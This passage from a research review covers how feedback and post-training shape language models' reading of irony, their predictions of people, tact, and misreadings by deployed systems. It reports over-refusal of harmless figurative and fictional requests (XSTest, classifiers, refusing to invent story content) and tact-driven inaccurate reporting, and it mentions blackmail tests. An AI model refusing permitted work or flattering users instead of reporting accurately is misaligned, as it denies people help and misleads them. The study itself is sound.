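| Llama 3.2 1B, imitation | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, preference training | 56.5 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, imitation | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, preference training | 70.9 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
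| Gemma 2 2B, imitation | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, preference training | 69.6 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

The paper reports an average gain of 11.12 percentage points from adding the reasoning. More than half of that gain comes from the first row, where training on answers alone had left Llama worse than it was before training. The other five rows average a gain of about 6 points, though in one of them adding the reasoning made the result worse.

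The content of the reasoning mattered, since scores fell steeply, in some cases to 2%, when Sravanthi and colleagues replaced the correct reasoning with the mistaken kind. A model that imitates written reasoning gets no response to anything it has said itself, yet when the training included the reasoning, imitation did slightly better than preference training for Llama and much better for Gemma. If Priya told Dan "I was being sarcastic, you sat there all evening", he would get a similar explanation, and so would someone who read the scene in a novel.

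The benefit carried over only weakly to figurative language. On three other sets of questions, most of them about figures of speech, Gemma averaged 59 before training, 57 after imitating answers alone and 62 after imitating answers with reasoning. Many of the remaining errors involved sarcasm, metaphor or hyperbole. In one, the model judged that a sarcastic remark about being stuck at work contradicted a sincere complaint about the same evening.

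*PragReST* (2026) describes a newer method that is even less social. A model writes its own reasoning about implied meaning, guided by a script, and then learns to produce such reasoning without the script.

### Which models predict what people do

Feedback might improve a model's reading of hints but still distort its picture of how people behave. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. In one game, two players divide a sum of money that loses value with each round of bargaining. In another, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to believe a seller who profits from every sale, regardless of the product's quality. The study also included a price negotiation and two classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma,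 in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or betray them.

The researchers gave each model the game so far and recorded the probabilities of the possible next moves, such as "accept" and "reject". In each pair, they judged the better model to be the one whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people did. They left out pairs in which both models predicted people poorly, or in which either model put too little probability on the permitted moves. They then ran the same comparison on games that people play only once and on choices between two lotteries.

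| | Pairs where the base model predicted better | Pairs where the post-trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 75 | 4 |
| Believing a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two classic games, played ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games. Post-trained models won by about 4.1 to 1 in games played once and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries.

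The two models in a pair share their pretraining, so the difference between them must come from post-training. General damage from post-training can't alone explain it, because then the post-trained versions should have lost everywhere. The format of the questions can't explain it either, because base models still won by about five to one when both versions got plain text, and also when both got the chat format that only the post-trained version had learned. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones.

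Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters reward answers that are cooperative and fair, while people in long games bluff and retaliate. In theory, the usual kind of reinforcement learning from ratings ends at

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives to answer x, r(x) is the answer's rating, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. To take invented numbers, suppose the original model gives 60% to turning down a mean offer out of spite and 40% to accepting it with good grace, and raters score good grace one unit higher. With β at 1, good grace rises to 64%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 83%. This has the same form as the formula that Bear and colleagues fitted to the first numbers that come to people's minds.

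However, the formula describes the answers a model gives. Applying it to what the model expects of strangers assumes that a model rewarded for being gracious will also expect them to be gracious. The results are consistent with that assumption but don't establish it, because a correlation measures how closely predictions track choices, not whether the predictions tend to overestimate people's kindness.

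"Normative" in this work also covers both what game theory prescribes and what is morally good. In games played once, post-trained models came closer than base models to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying the other player, which is not a moral ideal. Post-trained models seem to predict textbook behaviour, which is only sometimes virtuous.

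In the first round of a game, post-trained models were ahead in all three games where this could be checked. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in dividing money and by 56 to 1 in negotiating a price. Post-training seems to weaken the ability to predict how people respond to what someone has just done to them. Children learn a lot about these responses from siblings and playmates, but in these later rounds the models that had only read about them did better than those that had also received feedback.

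People in the repeated games all played against language models or against moves taken from one. In the first three games nobody told them this, and in the classic games they knew only that their opponent might be artificial. Both models in a pair had to predict the same choices, so the use of artificial opponents doesn't obviously favour either model, but people might hold grudges differently against someone they know, such as a brother. The 235 comparisons also include many closely related models, so they amount to fewer than 235 independent results.

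There is therefore fairly good evidence that feedback is one source of idealised predictions. The training text may also be a source, since most of the base models that Sivaprasad and colleagues tested already leaned towards the ideal.

### More than moral feedback

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss across hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The researchers gave models transcripts of whole sessions and measured how much probability each model assigned to what the participant did next. Base models predicted participants better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. But the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5,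 while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

Training models to process images also made them less human-like, by 0.07, though such training has little to do with raters' approval of good behaviour. Many of the tasks, such as judging whether "seaplane" is a word, had no moral content. So some of what looks like idealisation in post-trained models may be part of a more general drift away from human responses.

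Binz and colleagues found the loss in every type of experiment, which seems to conflict with the post-trained models' success on lotteries. The difference may be because the transcripts Binz and colleagues used include the participant's earlier choices, so a model has a history to work from, as in the later rounds of a game.

Extra training doesn't have to move a model away from people. Centaur, a model that researchers trained further on people's responses in such experiments, became better at predicting people even in experiments it hadn't seen, by 0.28 standard deviations. So training a model to match what people do moves it towards them, while training it to give correct or agreeable answers seems to move it away.

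### Tact and truth

Feedback also changes how far a model will soften the truth. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used an extension of the Rational Speech Act model in which a speaker weighs three aims:

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

The first term measures how well a remark informs the listener, and the second measures how good it makes the listener feel. The third measures how well it presents the speaker as someone with a particular balance of honesty and kindness. Each ω is the weight the speaker puts on the corresponding aim.

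In one scenario, the speaker privately rates a cake somebody has baked one star out of five. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, and the researchers estimate the weights that best fit many such choices. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose something like "not amazing".

The researchers further trained two models of seven or eight billion parameters, using two sets of feedback and two training methods for each, and tested them during training. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models generally gave more weight to the listener's feelings after feedback that stressed harmlessness than after feedback that stressed truthfulness and following instructions, but the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of feedback. Both models had already been through instruction training, so the experiment can't show how much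 of the difference between them came from pretraining.

The scenario states what the speaker really thinks of the cake, so a model that chooses a flattering remark may still have understood the situation. Researchers who scored only the model's remarks could mistake tact for a failure to see that the cake was bad. If a developer's feedback rewards tact, it could lead a model to give inaccurate reports even when it understands people well.

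### Small models with a caregiver

The feedback in all these experiments is unlike a parent's. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, came closer by basing the feedback on real caregivers' responses. They trained very small models on up to 10 million words that adults had said to children in the CHILDES recordings. From the same recordings, they trained other models to predict how a caregiver would respond to a given utterance. The small models then produced utterances and got the predicted response as a reward.

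The table shows how the reward changed the probability that an utterance was grammatical, in percentage points.

| Response that earned a reward | Model trained on 1 million words | Model trained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver doesn't need to ask "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver says "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
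| Caregiver is warm or approving | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver's reply stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Liu and colleagues tested only grammar and other properties of the models' utterances. Approval made the utterances longer but the grammar slightly worse, and the gains from "okay" and "yeah" could be due to chance. Different kinds of caregiver feedback evidently affect models differently. There is no reason to expect the same results for morals, since a mother's anger may show a toddler which rules matter.

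The models also received the feedback only as a number, without a caregiver's words or facial expression. None of the caregiver rewards reliably improved the models' ability to tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one, so the feedback may have changed their output more than their knowledge of language.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on conversations between children and caregivers. It picked a child's real reply over a random one of the same length in 64% of cases, compared with 58% for a model trained on more varied text. Preference training on real replies raised the first model's score to 68%, while rewards based on a larger model's replies or judgements lowered it slightly. On a standard test of basic world knowledge, the model scored about 50% both before and after feedback, the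 same as guessing.

The BabyLM competition tried interaction on a larger scale. For its 2025 round, *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) offered entrants an example in which a model was rewarded for any utterance unlikely to make a caregiver ask for clarification. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which a larger model rewrote a small model's continuations and the small model learned to prefer the rewritten versions. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), one of the winning entries, a larger model scored the small model's stories.

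Even so, models trained only on text generally did better on the competition's tests, which covered grammar, word learning, world knowledge and reading times. Choshen and colleagues report that no interactive entry outperformed the text-only ones, and the 2026 competition has no separate category for interaction. None of these interactive experiments appears to have tested irony, exaggeration or moral judgement.

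### Child-sized models on maxims and morals

Researchers have tested models of this size on conversation and on morals, but without varying the feedback. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) adapts a test in which two puppets answer a question and a child points out the silly answer. When asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet says "With milk" and the other says "In a cup". A model passes if it gives the sensible answer a higher probability. The table shows average percentages correct.

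| | Models trained on 10 million words | On 100 million words | OLMo 1B, on 3 trillion tokens | Children of six or seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 48 | 58 | 76 | 58 |
| Avoid redundancy | 47 | 59 | 83 | 78 |
| Be truthful | 69 | 74 | 83 | 100 |
| Be relevant | 61 | 70 | 84 | 100 |
| Be polite | 63 | 64 | 67 | 93 |

Extra text helped least with politeness, which is the closest of the five to morals. We might expect this if people learn manners from being told off, but it may also reflect how the test works. When someone asks "Do you like my dress?", the rude answer is "I hate it", and a model may give that answer a high probability even if it can classify the answer as rude. The children's figures come from only eight children, and OLMo 1B is a small model by current standards.

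A rare moral test of such models has similar limits. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), in *Mini Minds*, trained two models on 10 million words, without anything like a caregiver, and tested them on questions from ETHICS. One had extra training on the moral questions and got 65% right on justice and 74% on virtue. The other saw only a few examples and got 51% right on justice and 53% on everyday morality, close to guessing.

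### The experiment still missing

A decisive experiment would need models with enough language ability to take the test. BabyLlama, a model trained on 100 million words, answered a question about what it likes to do in summer by repeating the question and adding that "The months are hotter and colder", according to *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025). If such a model failed to understand Priya, its poor language ability would explain the failure better than its lack of social interaction. A better starting point would be an open base model, such as one from the Olmo family, at a size where it interprets some irony correctly and some incorrectly.

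Researchers could then train four copies of it:

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Reader | More ordinary text |
| Speaker | Conversations with partners who respond to what it says |
| Eavesdropper | Written transcripts of the speaker's conversations |
| Assistant | Ratings of its answers, as in ordinary post-training |

The partners would laugh, take offence, tease and demand apologies when the speaker misjudged a remark. The eavesdropper would see the same conversations without taking part. If the speaker then misread less than the eavesdropper, getting replies to its own remarks would matter in itself. If the two did equally well and both did better than the reader, the benefit would come from information that writing usually leaves out, which developers could supply as text. If only the assistant came to overestimate how well people behave, ratings would be the likely cause.

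People would make the best conversation partners, though thousands of hours of their time would cost a lot. A language model would be cheaper, but it learned from text how people take offence, so a speaker that improved by talking to it might only be absorbing what the larger model had read.

The tests would need matched versions of every item. Priya's thanks would be sincere in one version and ironic in the other, and the thief's story would have an admiring narrator in one and a disapproving narrator in the other. After "everybody lies", a copy should give both the columnist's view of how common lying is and its own. For "a good person always keeps promises", it should give what people ought to do, what most people do, and whether the speaker would allow exceptions.

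Researchers should also train further copies on some of these texts to test for errors of learning, and probes could help detect errors of report. Adults should take the same tests, as should children old enough to follow them.

Each copy of the model would have to answer about 1,100 independent questions for researchers to distinguish 75% correct from 80% with the usual statistical safeguards. Fewer might be enough if all the copies answered the same questions. Cao and colleagues used only 20 television scenes in each language to test irony. Researchers should also repeat the training from several random starting points, as Liu and colleagues did.

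If the speaker did no better than the eavesdropper, that would count against the idea that getting replies matters, at least for a model already trained on so much text. It wouldn't rule out the idea that children learn because they want people to like them, since nobody has shown that changing a model's parameters with a reward resembles a child's wish to win back a friend after a quarrel.

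## Misreadings reported from systems in use

Companies use language models and simpler programs to read jokes, threats and requests for stories, and some of the mistakes have made the news. These products often combine several programs, such as a search engine that picks a text and a model that summarises it, so blaming "the AI" can hide which part failed.

### One small rock a day

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, to everyone in the United States. When someone asked how many rocks to eat, the overview cited geologists and answered that "you should eat at least one small rock per day". It also suggested hiding rocks in ice cream and peanut butter (The Journal, 2024). The advice came from The Onion, a satirical website. Many of the odd overviews shared that month were faked screenshots, but this one was real. A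 Platformer journalist got overviews recommending one to three rocks a day (*Google’s AI search setback*).

Google explains in *AI Overviews*, its post about these mistakes, that the feature doesn't answer from training data alone. A search component finds web pages, and the model writes a summary based on them. Practically nobody had previously asked how many rocks to eat, and few websites discuss the question seriously. One of the only pages on the subject was a copy of the Onion article on a geological software firm's site. The Onion's name helps visitors to its own site recognize satire, but it is a weaker clue on the firm's site. Even so, most adults would probably recognize the joke by the time they reached the part about ice cream.

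Google's overview seems to have taken a joke about eating rocks literally, which would be an error of interpretation. But Google built the overviews to show only information that top search results support, so the model may have repeated the claim even if it would identify it as a joke when asked. That would be an error of report. The overview alone isn't enough to tell which error occurred. An error of learning is less likely, because the model was working from a page that recommended eating rocks.

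Another overview advised mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Google traced this advice to a discussion forum and mentioned it among examples of "sarcastic or troll-y content". A forum joke resembles Priya's remark to Dan more than an Onion article does, because it is short and its meaning may depend on what other people have just said. If the search component passes on only the comment, the model lacks the context that a person reading the thread would have.

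Google responded with more than a dozen changes, and those it describes mostly control what the model summarises and when an overview appears. For example, it limited the use of satire and posts by ordinary users, and stopped showing overviews for some nonsensical questions. These changes could prevent many embarrassing answers without making the model any better at recognising a joke. They also didn't work immediately, since Fortune (2024) reported in mid-June that the glue advice was still appearing.

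Overviews still contain many errors in 2026, but the available figures don't show how many come from satire. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that one in nine claims lacked support from the sources cited, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. The rock advice would have passed such a check, because the page it cited did tell people to eat rocks. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, describes a ruling that gives the company a stronger reason to keep jokes out of its overviews, whether or not its models understand them.

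Invented material can fool people too. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes checking a company registered by a Texas businessman he had been investigating for weeks. Its website advertised oil storage from Houston to Rotterdam, and Elliott briefly panicked that he had missed a major business. The company was real, but its website was fictional, and the phone numbers listed online for the company also belonged to a baklava caterer and a taxi service. Elliott says the website and Google's unreliable answers had drawn him into a feedback loop. Believing the website is a different mistake from taking The Onion literally, because satirists expect readers to see through what they write and this website gave few signs that it was invented.

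### A joke about Thursday

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting online with classmates through her school account. Her friends had teased her about her tan that day and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle, a program that monitors students' accounts, flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), reports that she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

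Her mother called the comments wrong and stupid, but said the context showed that they weren't a threat. She blamed technology that picks up "random words" and ignores context. If she is right about how Gaggle works, the program didn't interpret what the girl meant, so its mistake is weak evidence about language models. Lurye describes the software as using artificial intelligence but doesn't specify what kind. Even an excellent reader might have misunderstood the message on its own. If the teasing took place out loud, nothing in the chat would have explained the joke.

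School officials and police also had several chances to correct the mistake, and unlike the software, they could have asked the girl's friends what she meant. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so staff who suspected a joke may have felt they had no choice. Gaggle's chief executive says the product is meant to help adults step in before a problem becomes a police matter, and that the school misused it. On his account, an alert means that someone should read the message, not that the threat is real.

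Lurye also describes a girl who joked about school shootings in a private story on Snapchat, a messaging app. Here too, the detection software only picked up the joke. The company then alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

The best comparison with human readers comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials reviewed them and judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. Over 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Lawrence officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The analysis has no count of how many nonissues were jokes.

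Even when two-thirds of its alerts are false, the software may misread only a small share of harmless messages. In an invented example, students write a million messages, 100 of which are real causes for concern. A program flags 90 of those and about 200 harmless messages, or one in every 5,000. Roughly 69% of its 290 alerts are false, although it correctly ignored 99.98% of the harmless messages. To calculate the real error rate, researchers would need to know how many jokes the software ignored. Lurye reports that companies keep even their false-alert rates private, so the public learns them only where schools keep their own records.

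### Killing time at the airport

Assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests because of a violent figure of speech or a fictional crime. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. They tested Meta's Llama 2 and a small model from Mistral with and without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model fully or partly refused.

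| | Figures of speech | Games, sport and film | Private details of fictional characters | All ten types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 36 | 72 | 44 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 16 | 36 | 48 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 4 | 56 | 8 |

Some replies clearly took the question literally. When asked how to make one's wife explode with laughter, the Mistral model warned that this could be dangerous. But most of Llama 2's refusals of figurative questions were partial. For example, it declined to suggest illegal ways of "killing time" at an airport, then listed pleasant ways to pass the time there, which shows that it had identified the intended meaning despite responding to the literal one. When it refused questions about games, its replies mostly acknowledged that the violence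 was fictional. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words.

Removing the system prompt halved Llama 2's refusals, and adding one raised Mistral's from 2% to 19%. A lack of social learning can't explain these changes, because each model had the same parameters, and so had learned the same things, with and without the prompt. It might still explain why a cautious instruction leads a model to refuse a request containing a harmless figure of speech, but training that rewards refusing anything with the word "kill" in it would explain that at least as well.

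Current models rarely refuse simple questions like these. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put the same 250 questions to six models in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them, and three, including Claude Opus 5, refused only one each. But XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar questions. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the six models refused between 15% and 45%. Jordan doesn't report separate rates for figurative or fictional requests, so it isn't clear how many of these refusals involved misreading either.

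Refusals often come from classifiers, separate programs that providers run to block requests before or while the model answers. Across all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's tests, some of them harmful, classifiers blocked Opus 5 from answering 794, and the model itself refused 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, Opus 5 refused 6.2%, the lowest rate of the six models. Its classifier blocked a further 17.4%, and counting both gives Opus 5 the third-highest rate.

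Anthropic says it deliberately launched its Fable 5 model with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release. A harmless request can therefore fail because the developer accepted false alarms to launch sooner. In June 2026 the company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers for AI development. According to Anthropic's support pages, some blocked requests to Fable 5 go to another Claude model, so a false alarm doesn't always leave the user without an answer.

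Developers also have to balance avoiding false alarms against resisting attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) compared 121 models and found that those better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers tended to do worse at answering harmless questions (a moderate correlation of −0.39). This fits the idea that many refusals reflect how cautious a developer wants a model to be.

### Refusing to make things up

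Models still refuse some harmless requests for fiction. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) asked many models to help design interactive stories. Fable 5's safeguards blocked four harmless requests, including two for puzzles, as "violative cyber content", and did so again on several retries. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Some refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again, and others when they said the content was fictitious.

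Some models mistook an invitation to invent something for a question about an existing game. In one task, they received part of a game's design and were expected to invent the rest, including the story behind a character's childhood fear of bananas. They typically replied that they didn't know of any such game and didn't want to make things up.

This is the clearest error of interpretation among the refusals, because nothing about a fear of bananas looks dangerous. The models may have learned the habit in post-training, where developers try to stop them from inventing facts. The request was also short of clues, and the problem went away when Koenitz and colleagues told the models to act as a narrative designer inventing content. So the models could write fiction once they knew that the user wanted it. A colleague on the design team would have known that from the start. (Anthropic's researchers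 suspect the opposite mistake in their blackmail tests, where Claude may have treated a supposedly real company as part of a story.)

### The jokes that nobody reports

News reports show that these failures happen and that some do serious harm, but they are a poor guide to how often systems misread people, because people rarely share screenshots of correct results, such as an overview that left out an Onion article. Google says it found policy violations on fewer than one in seven million of the distinct searches that produced an overview. But that figure covers only content that broke Google's rules, such as harmful information, and not every joke that an overview repeated as fact.

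The reports can also make errors look more systematic than they are. An overview that recommends eating rocks stands out because it is funny, but it is hard to notice when an overview ignores a true but strange-sounding fact because it resembles satire. Alerts from monitoring software have the same bias. The software issues an alert when it mistakes a joke for a threat, but not when it mistakes a threat for a joke, and that second mistake may come to light only if someone gets hurt. Its alerts would therefore include many overly literal readings even if it made both mistakes equally often.

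Old incidents are also weak evidence about current models. Gemini-3.5-Flash did slightly better than native speakers on irony from television comedies, so the model behind the 2024 overviews may have had trouble with jokes that Google's newer models would recognise. But a product can still repeat satire if its search component supplies a joke without its context, or if the model isn't instructed to check whether the writer was serious.

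Companies could use records they already hold to measure the problem. Google could take a random sample of searches for which its search component retrieved satire, then count how often the overview repeated the joke, identified it as a joke or left it out. People who saw the same pages without the publisher's name could judge which were serious. A school district could ask staff to read a random sample of messages that the software didn't flag, though students might reasonably object to even more adults reading their chats.
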